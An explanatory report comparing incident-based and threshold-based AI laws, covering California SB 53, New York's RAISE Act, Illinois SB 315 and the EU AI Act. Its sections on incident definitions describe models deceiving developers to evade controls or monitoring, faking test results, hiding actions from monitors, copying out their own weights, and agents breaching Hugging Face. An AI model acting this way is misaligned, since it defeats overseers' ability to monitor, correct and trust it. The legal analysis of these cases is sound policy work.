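# Event-triggered and structure-triggered oversight of AI: what each kind of rule catches and misses

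## What event triggers and structure triggers are

In AI regulation, a trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty or power apply. An event trigger is something that happens, such as a system injuring someone, a company discovering a safety failure, or a victim suing over a loss. A structure trigger is a standing feature of a model or a company, such as the amount of computing used to train the model, the company's revenue, its number of users, or the number of other firms that depend on it. Duties under a structure trigger apply whether or not anything has gone wrong.

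The relevant laws are recent and mostly concern general-purpose AI models, also called foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The most capable models at any given time are called "frontier" models, and a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. California enacted a frontier AI law in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, and New York and Illinois now have similar laws.

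*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes an evidence dilemma for lawmakers, in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. An event trigger leans towards waiting, since the duty begins when the evidence appears, while a structure trigger leans towards acting early, on a guess about who is likely to be dangerous.

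### Whom, when and what

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the central problem of scope as deciding which entities must comply with which obligations. A regime must also specify when each obligation applies. Triggers determine who is covered and when, but not what the covered party must do.

An aircraft accident is an event trigger. The operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board after an accident, but not after an uneventful flight. A bank's size can be a structure trigger. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, even in good years.

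One law can use both event and structure triggers. US workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping logs of work injuries, so head count determines who must keep a log, and an injury determines when an entry is needed. California's frontier AI law works the same way. Under the text in *California SB 53* (2025), from the AI legislation database AGORA, which companies are covered depends on training compute, and the heavier duties also depend on revenue. A covered company must send the state an incident report only after it discovers a "critical safety incident".

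Disputes about AI law often treat the three questions as one. Someone who finds a duty too heavy may object to the trigger, even though a lighter duty would resolve the complaint just as well. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) keep the questions separate. They argue about which fact should bring a developer under the law, and say their answer is compatible with requirements from mild to strict.

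### Standing features and how to count them

Most structure triggers written for AI so far use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The usual threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26, ten times as much, in the United States.

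FLOP measures an amount of compute, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. People often confuse the two units. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, describe the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed 2024 bill as operations per second.

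There is less agreement on which computing to count than on the unit for measuring it. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The EU rule also counts later fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the harder questions of whether to count a run twice if it crashes and restarts, and how to treat a small model whose design a larger, regulated model discovered.

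Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four families, by what they measure:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, where they place training compute;
- properties of the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- impact, such as the number of commercial users.

The measures used as triggers become known at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, because it has to budget for it. Test results are available only once the model exists, and impact can be measured only once people use it, so a law can hardly make duties about training data depend on how many customers a model later attracts. It also matters who does the measuring. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI policy that let firms decide whether they were in scope, which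 led to widespread "null compliance".

They are wary of company-wide measures such as head count, because leading AI developers can look small by that measure, while a very large company in another industry that is only trying out AI would fall under the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan still want the trigger to be a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute. The two positions are closer than they look, because a threshold based on AI spending counts only the AI part of a business. It could still miss a small developer that builds something powerful for little money.

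A regulator can also designate a firm or model by name as subject to a rule, with or without a numerical threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the regulator may also weigh test results, the size of the training data or the model's reach among businesses.

### Incidents, near misses and liability

An incident is an event that a law treats as reportable, usually because an AI system has caused harm or escaped control. The California, New York and Illinois laws use the term "critical safety incident" and the EU AI Act uses "serious incident", though the definitions differ a good deal. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing too close but landing safely.

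*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument with a binding duty to report near misses. Korea's guidance for the financial sector comes closest, calling for a report to the supervisor when there is a concern that an incident may occur. The survey also describes a problem with reusing older reporting channels for AI. These channels keep their original triggers, so an AI incident that involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may create no duty to report, however severe its consequences.

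Lawsuits for damages also have an event trigger, which is harm. The two main liability rules are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took too little care. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) model this with a firm's level of precaution x and a legal standard s, where the firm pays the whole damage when x < s and nothing otherwise. Under strict liability, the firm pays in both cases. Either rule is weaker against a firm that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it causes. This is one of the four considerations that Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, uses to choose between lawsuits and safety rules.

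### Ex post, ex ante and thresholds

Legal and economic writers usually use the terms "ex post" (after the fact) and "ex ante" (before the fact) rather than event and structure triggers. Kolstad and colleagues call a policy ex ante if it affects an activity before harm arises, as safety standards and pollution taxes do, and ex post if it operates only after harm has occurred, as liability does. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur* describes tort and criminal law as mostly ex post, and car mileage standards and junk food taxes as ex ante. US drug law combines the two approaches, requiring manufacturers to test a drug before selling it and holding them strictly liable for the injuries it causes.

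Most event triggers belong to ex post rules and most structure triggers to ex ante rules, but the two distinctions are different. Ex ante and ex post describe when the law acts relative to harm (or to the regulated activity), whereas a trigger is the fact that makes the law apply. An ex ante rule need not have a meaningful structure trigger; a speed limit, for example, binds every driver. A duty to report a near miss has an event trigger although no harm has occurred, so it would be ex ante by the definition of Kolstad and colleagues. It would be ex post under the AI Now Institute's glossary entry *Ex post*, which draws the line where the regulated activity begins.

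The other common term is "threshold", which Bommasani and colleagues define as a decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to anything above that value. Most thresholds in AI policy are structure triggers, but an event definition can also include a threshold, as when a law counts only incidents above a certain number of deaths.

Any trigger can be under-inclusive, missing risks it should catch, or over-inclusive, catching cases that pose little risk. Some error is unavoidable because most risks vary by degree, while a threshold draws a sharp line. A threshold also stands in for something harder to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would define frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on broad tests, and explains that regulators use compute, revenue and spending as proxies.

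Ball and Ramakrishnan find that a compute threshold can cover too few models or too many. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP yet beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Event triggers can cover too much as well. Bommasani and colleagues warn that overly broad reporting criteria can bury the important reports, and they advise starting with a narrow set of harms.

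### Capability triggers

A capability trigger applies when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. It shares features with both structure triggers and event triggers. The ability is a lasting feature of the model, so the duty can apply before anyone is harmed, as with a structure trigger. But nobody knows about the ability until someone runs the test, and the result comes on a particular day, much like news of an incident.

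The companies adopted this design before legislatures did. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which capability thresholds call for stronger security and controls on release. California's law builds on that practice by requiring large developers to define and publish their own thresholds. Congress may go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three federal proposals under consideration in December 2026 that would each set up a testing regime under a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models.

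A capability trigger is hard to use alone, because something has to determine who must run the tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes a two-stage system in which the government tests every model above a compute threshold and restricts only those whose results warrant it. Compute then serves as an inexpensive filter, and a developer whose model is included unnecessarily faces an evaluation instead of a ban.

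Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can yet write triggers of this kind. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and the properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to observe. They add that part of the purpose of regulation is to gather evidence before danger is obvious. The objection is now somewhat weaker for hacking, because models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, but it looks stronger for a tendency to deceive.

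The laboratories are also discussing a measure that can be used without a list of dangers. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. A company would cross each limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the discussion on behalf of Anthropic but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code.

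### The risks to test them against

Most frontier AI laws focus on sudden, large-scale harm, such as a cyberattack or biological weapon that a model helped create and that hurts many people at once. These disasters are easy to recognise as events, but a duty that begins after the disaster comes too late for its victims, and the company responsible may be unable to pay damages.

Failures inside a laboratory involve a model that customers do not yet have, or a version they will never have. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a system that speeds up work on its own successor is labeled research but functions as a system in operation, so rules that separate research from operation have trouble classifying it. The harm may also stay small or fall on an outsider. When OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026, California officials said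 the breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, regards the same incident as reportable in Europe.

Some capable models take relatively little compute to train. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the later stages of training, and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply notes that Anthropic's strongest models may still exceed 10^26 FLOP. Compute used when a model runs also matters, because a model that spends longer on a question often answers better. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds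 that no existing threshold counts this inference compute.

A standing condition is a continuing harm that builds up slowly across many people, with no single event to mark it. Suppose thousands of employers use the same screening software, and it turns down qualified applicants from one group slightly too often. No single rejection would make anyone file an incident report. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out such harm because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident".

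The remaining class is integration, the degree to which other firms and services depend on one provider, so that its failure would spread to them as a bank's failure can spread to its creditors. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) bases its proposal on Basel III, the international rules for bank safety, and would tie a developer's duties to its footprint as well as to the capability of its models. Training compute is a poor measure of integration, since thousands of products can depend on a modest model. The EU AI Act comes closer by letting the regulator consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users, though that figure does not show how many of them could switch to another provider if the model failed.

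## Legal texts: which AI incidents must be reported

Whether an event trigger catches any of these risks depends on how the law defines the event. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy the definition in California's SB 53 almost exactly. The EU AI Act uses a much broader definition of harm, and a voluntary code adds security breaches to it.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Under the California text that AGORA reproduces, any of these counts as a "critical safety incident":

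- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or copying or alteration of them, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if some further conditions hold.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The same list appears in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

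Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. The stolen-weights and loss-of-control categories require physical harm, though a minor injury to one person is enough. If thieves use a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the weights category does not apply, however large the losses. None of the three acts defines "loss of control".

The catastrophic harm category counts property damage, but only above a very high threshold. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that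 would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere, and from lawful federal activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

It is unclear whether the harm itself has to reach those numbers. Suppose a model gives expert help to someone who releases a pathogen, and 20 people die. On a broad reading, the risk has materialised because this is the kind of attack the definition describes, and any resulting harm is reportable. On a narrow reading, the risk has not materialised, because it only counts as catastrophic if it is a risk of more than 50 casualties. The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better. The loss-of-control category would not cover this case either, because the model did what its user wanted.

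### The category that needs no harm

The deception category is the closest thing in the state acts to a near-miss rule, but it is narrow because it applies only when every element is present.

The model must use deceptive techniques, so a model that openly ignores an instruction, or uses a permission that someone left open by mistake, does not qualify. It must use them against its own developer, so lying to a customer or to another company's security staff is not enough. The aim must be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, although the wording does not require the model to succeed. A model that fakes a test result to get a better score has deceived its developer, but it is arguable whether a scoring program is a "control".

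The behaviour must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers and outside testers deliberately try to elicit deception from models, and without this exclusion every successful attempt could be reportable. The exclusion does not cover all testing. If a model hides its actions from a monitor during an ordinary coding test, the behaviour should still count, because the test was not designed to elicit deception.

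Finally, the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion apply again. The acts do not specify the baseline for the increase. It could be the risk the developer estimated before release, the risk from comparable models, or the risk a day earlier. The developer is the first to judge whether the episode meets this test, and if it concludes that the episode does not, it need not file a report for officials to review.

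The definition is wider in that all four categories apply to models the developer has never released. This is because a "frontier model" is one trained above a compute threshold, whether or not customers can use it. Each state's reporting form must also cover whether the incident involved internal use.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, counted either from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 72 hours will normally start with reasonable belief, which presumably comes before a determination. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but counts only from reasonable belief. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's legislators won the shorter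 deadline from Governor Kathy Hochul, who had proposed California's terms.

When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. A California developer that suspects an incident can argue that it has not yet "discovered" one, and can investigate for weeks before its 15 days begin. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period runs during the investigation.

All three states shorten the period to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. This duty to warn applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, and most categories of incident require an actual injury. A developer that learns of a plan to use its stolen model in an attack tomorrow would therefore have no 24-hour duty under these acts, unless the model had also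 deceived the developer in the way just described. Other laws might still require a warning.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, gives Illinois a 15-day deadline, but the enacted text has 72 hours. It also has SB 53 beginning in January 2027, whereas *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a memo by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives 1 January 2026. The memo's date is correct. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and sets no later start for the reporting duty, and by default a California statute takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after enactment. In SB 53, 2027 is when the state's annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed begin.

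Only California's reporting duty is currently in force. New York's begins on 1 January 2027, after an amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives the same effective date for Illinois.

Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. A report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and, on the state's form, whether the incident involved internal use. The developer need not explain the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat. It may, but need not, amend the report if it learns more.

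Members of the public can report incidents too. In California they use the same portal as developers, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the law from the state's emergency office, Cal OES. Officials must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Developers' reports are exempt from public records requests in all three states, so outsiders will see only the anonymised annual summaries.

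The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty applies only to "large" ones, which the acts define by revenue. Smaller frontier developers therefore face no fine under these acts for failing to report.

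Each act lets officials designate a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter, and a developer that meets that standard then satisfies the state reporting duty. Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Two duties in the Act use this definition.

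Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a single death is enough for a serious incident. The definition sets no 50-casualty threshold and no dollar threshold for harm to property or the environment, and the causal link can be indirect. Its fundamental-rights item also covers non-physical harm, such as unlawful discrimination by a hiring system. CSIS includes a serious cybersecurity breach in the Act's definition, but that item comes from the Code of Practice, not Article 3(49).

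Article 73 applies the definition to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring, credit or law enforcement. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can file an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. After reporting, it must investigate the incident and take corrective action. The state acts do not require either step after an incident.

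Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's nearest equivalent to frontier models. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not set a specific number of days.

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Providers can sign this voluntary code and use it to demonstrate compliance. According to CSIS, the deadline depends on the kind of harm. A provider has two days to report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days if somebody dies. It has 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

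The cybersecurity tier expressly includes the exfiltration of model weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. The Code also requires more follow-up after the first report than the state acts do. The provider must send updates until the incident is resolved, then a final report analyzing the cause.

The EU also allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

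### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as employment and education. For systems that are products under existing EU safety law, or safety components of such products, it moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

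Formally, the delay does not cover Article 73. The new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Under the amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. Chapter IX is not one of them, so the duty to report has applied since that day, as the European Commission had indicated in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

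In practice, the duty applies to almost no one yet. It binds providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk (Section 1 of Chapter III). The most natural reading is that no provider clearly owes an Article 73 report before December 2027. A regulator could argue that a hiring tool is high-risk by nature, whatever the date, but the provider could reasonably reply that the classification rules do not apply yet. Final guidance on Article 73 could help settle the question, but the Commission had still not published it as of July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

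For general-purpose models, Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change it. The Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Is harm needed? | Are near misses covered? | Are unreleased models covered? | Can small incidents be added together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Only deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | No; the casualty and damage figures apply to a single incident |
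| EU Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Yes, though a breach of fundamental-rights obligations counts without injury | No | No; the system must be on the EU market | Mostly no; "widespread infringement" comes closest |
| EU Article 55 (systemic-risk models) | Yes, as under Article 73 | No | Unclear | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, except for serious cybersecurity breaches | Not on their own | Unclear | No, though similar serious incidents can share a report |

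The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, which suggests that an accident with an unreleased model falls outside Article 55. But the Act's preamble expects a provider to report when either the development or the use of a systemic-risk model causes a serious incident. An accident during development therefore fits the preamble but may be exempt. Whether the provider must report it is hardest to settle for a model that the company never intends to sell.

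The other is "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the draft guidance as covering the reporting of these infringements alongside serious incidents. The reporting rules could therefore cover a standing condition such as the screening software that turns down one group slightly too often. However, Article 73 sets a two-day deadline for widespread infringements as part of the ordinary duty to report serious incidents, so it is uncertain whether an infringement must be reported on its own. The provider would also have to notice the pattern before it could report it.

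### Stolen weights and no known injury

Suppose intruders copy the weights of a company's most capable model. The company finds out a week later and knows of no injuries.

In California, New York and Illinois, the developer has nothing to report. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control both require a death or injury, and there was none. The theft doesn't fit the catastrophic harm category either. A lawyer might argue that it does, since the acts count intangible property and the weights could be worth more than $1 billion, but the loss has to come from a model doing one of the listed things, and here people took the model.

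The answer can change if the model copies itself out. A model that sends its own weights to an outside server while hiding this from its monitors has used deception to subvert its developer's controls. The company must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. One could defend treating self-copying differently from theft because self-copying reveals something alarming about the model. But the distinction is an odd measure of danger to the public, because the thieves may well be the more immediate threat.

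If the thieves later use the model and somebody is injured, the original theft becomes reportable. But the company must first learn of the injury and connect it to the stolen copy, and it will have no logs from a model running on somebody else's computers.

SB 53 uses a wider definition for its whistleblower protections. Under that definition, a theft of weights also counts if it results in property damage or loss, and the model need not exceed the compute threshold. This helps determine which employees are protected when they speak up, but does not change what the company must report. The theft might also show that a large developer had failed to follow its own published security practices, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million, but the company has no duty to report the theft to the Attorney General.

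In Europe, Article 73 does not apply, because the theft is not a malfunction of a high-risk system. Under the Code of Practice, the company must send the AI Office a first report within five days. It is less clear what a provider that has not signed the Code must report, because theft is not among the harms listed in Article 3(49). The AI Office would have to argue that losing control of the weights is "serious harm to property", or that the theft has already led to one of the other listed harms.

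## Legal texts: which models and companies are covered

In California, New York and Illinois, a company has to report a critical safety incident only if it has trained a large enough model. Even the event-triggered parts of these laws therefore depend on a structure trigger, and a developer below the threshold does not have to report an incident however much harm its model does. The same thresholds determine who must publish a safety plan, describe internal risks to officials or hire an auditor. Those duties apply whether or not anything has gone wrong.

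### The EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, so the Commission does not have to prove how capable each one is.

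The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, so the notice can be due before training ends. In the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, a company whose training method wasted much of its compute could submit test scores well below those of the leading models. The company bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

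The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the factors to consider, including the number of weights, the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and how many business and individual users it has. The model must have capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a model that a great many firms rely on could qualify without being at the frontier. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

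The Commission can designate models that fall below the compute threshold, but only if it notices them. Strictly, a provider must notify the Commission if its model matches the most advanced ones, regardless of compute. But below 10^25 FLOP there is no presumption that a model does, and the provider is the first to judge whether it does.

According to CSIS, providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents, and ensure cybersecurity. Those that sign the Code of Practice also agree to outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. Providers of smaller general-purpose models, starting at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, need only technical documentation and a copyright policy.

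### SB 1047 and the 10^26 line

The US threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from Biden's 2023 executive order, and most state bills have used it since. California's SB 1047, the first of these bills to attract wide attention, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Legislators added the cost condition during the session to ease the over-inclusion problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

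It included new liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled "critical harms", a requirement to build in a full shutdown capability, and a duty on cloud companies to monitor their customers' AI development, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) in *The State of State AI Law*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it covered too little. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could falsely reassure the public, and that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Later models partly support him, since o1-mini and most of the 2026 Claude models performed well on less than 10^26 FLOP. But those models came from leading laboratories. A dangerous specialised model from a small developer is a harder case. The current state laws miss it because its compute is too low, and it is probably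 not a "foundation model" either, since that term requires broad training data and general-purpose output. Biden's order had at least set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test for its main duties. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 has no liability rule, no shutdown requirement and no duties for cloud companies. The legislature addressed the small-model problem in the act's findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

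### What the state laws count

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a frontier model. It sets a computing threshold that covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Unlike the EU's guidance, the definition does not mention the computing used to generate artificial training data, so a developer could plausibly leave it out. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

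Coverage is less clear when a company fine-tunes somebody else's model. If a small firm lightly modifies a freely available model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the modified model still exceeds the threshold. The firm is probably not covered in California and New York, because a frontier developer there must itself have used, or intend to use, compute above the threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

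The threshold also applies to each model separately, even for a company that is far over it. Suppose a developer has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and five others with 8 × 10^25 each. The first model makes the company a frontier developer, but the company's published framework, release reports and incident reports need to cover only that model. California encourages but does not require incident reports about other foundation models. For example, this rule excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026.

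### Revenue and spending tests

The heavier state duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must meet the compute test and have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. That total includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are under its control or share an owner with it. A firm therefore cannot avoid these duties by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary.

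All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI, so a retailer with more than $500 million in annual sales would be a large developer if it trained a single frontier model. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had few customers would not be a large developer. A company whose sales first pass $500 million in March stays outside the category until the following January.

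| Law or bill | Status | Test for the main duties | Does it require outside audits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | Model over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Replaced in 2026 | More than $100 million spent on training compute | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Model over 10^26 FLOP; company revenue over $500 million | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | No |
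| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Yes, from 2028 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Pending in June 2026 | Same as SB 53 | No |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending in June 2026 | $100 million on compute in 12 months, and $5 million on one model | Yes |

In March 2026, New York amended the RAISE Act to identify companies with extra obligations by revenue instead of spending. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that this narrowed the group. The first version also covered models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, if they cost at least $5 million. CSIS traces that clause to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that reportedly cost about $6 million, and suggests that legislators dropped the clause because other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the wording would miss.

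Michigan's bill takes a broader approach to the same problem. Its $5 million test can cover a cheap model made by any technique. Its $100 million test excludes small laboratories and counts spending on the many experiments that lead to a cheap final run.

Revenue is easy to check and identifies companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is a weaker indicator of danger than spending. A revenue threshold also exempts from the main duties the developers most likely to be unable to pay court-ordered damages, although a start-up with enough investment could still pay for a good deal of harm.

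### What coverage requires

The text of SB 53 from AGORA places some duties on frontier developers below the revenue line, although CSIS describes the law as covering only companies above it. These smaller developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

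A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, responds to them, protects unreleased weights and handles incidents. The company reviews the framework every year and must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Its report on each new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders were involved. None of the three state laws lets officials block a release. The first version of New York's act would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

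The duty most relevant to failures inside a laboratory requires a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, even if no incident has occurred. The duty covers only assessments the company has made, but its framework must explain how it assesses internal risk, and it breaks the law if it does not follow that framework. California lets the developer choose the alternative schedule, while the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, requires the state office to agree to it. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

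Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent yearly audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company becomes a large developer if that is later. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

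The audit tests whether the company has met the law's transparency requirements and followed its own framework. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that follows a weak framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a broader audit that also evaluates the company's practices, including its security and internal use of models, against industry best practice.

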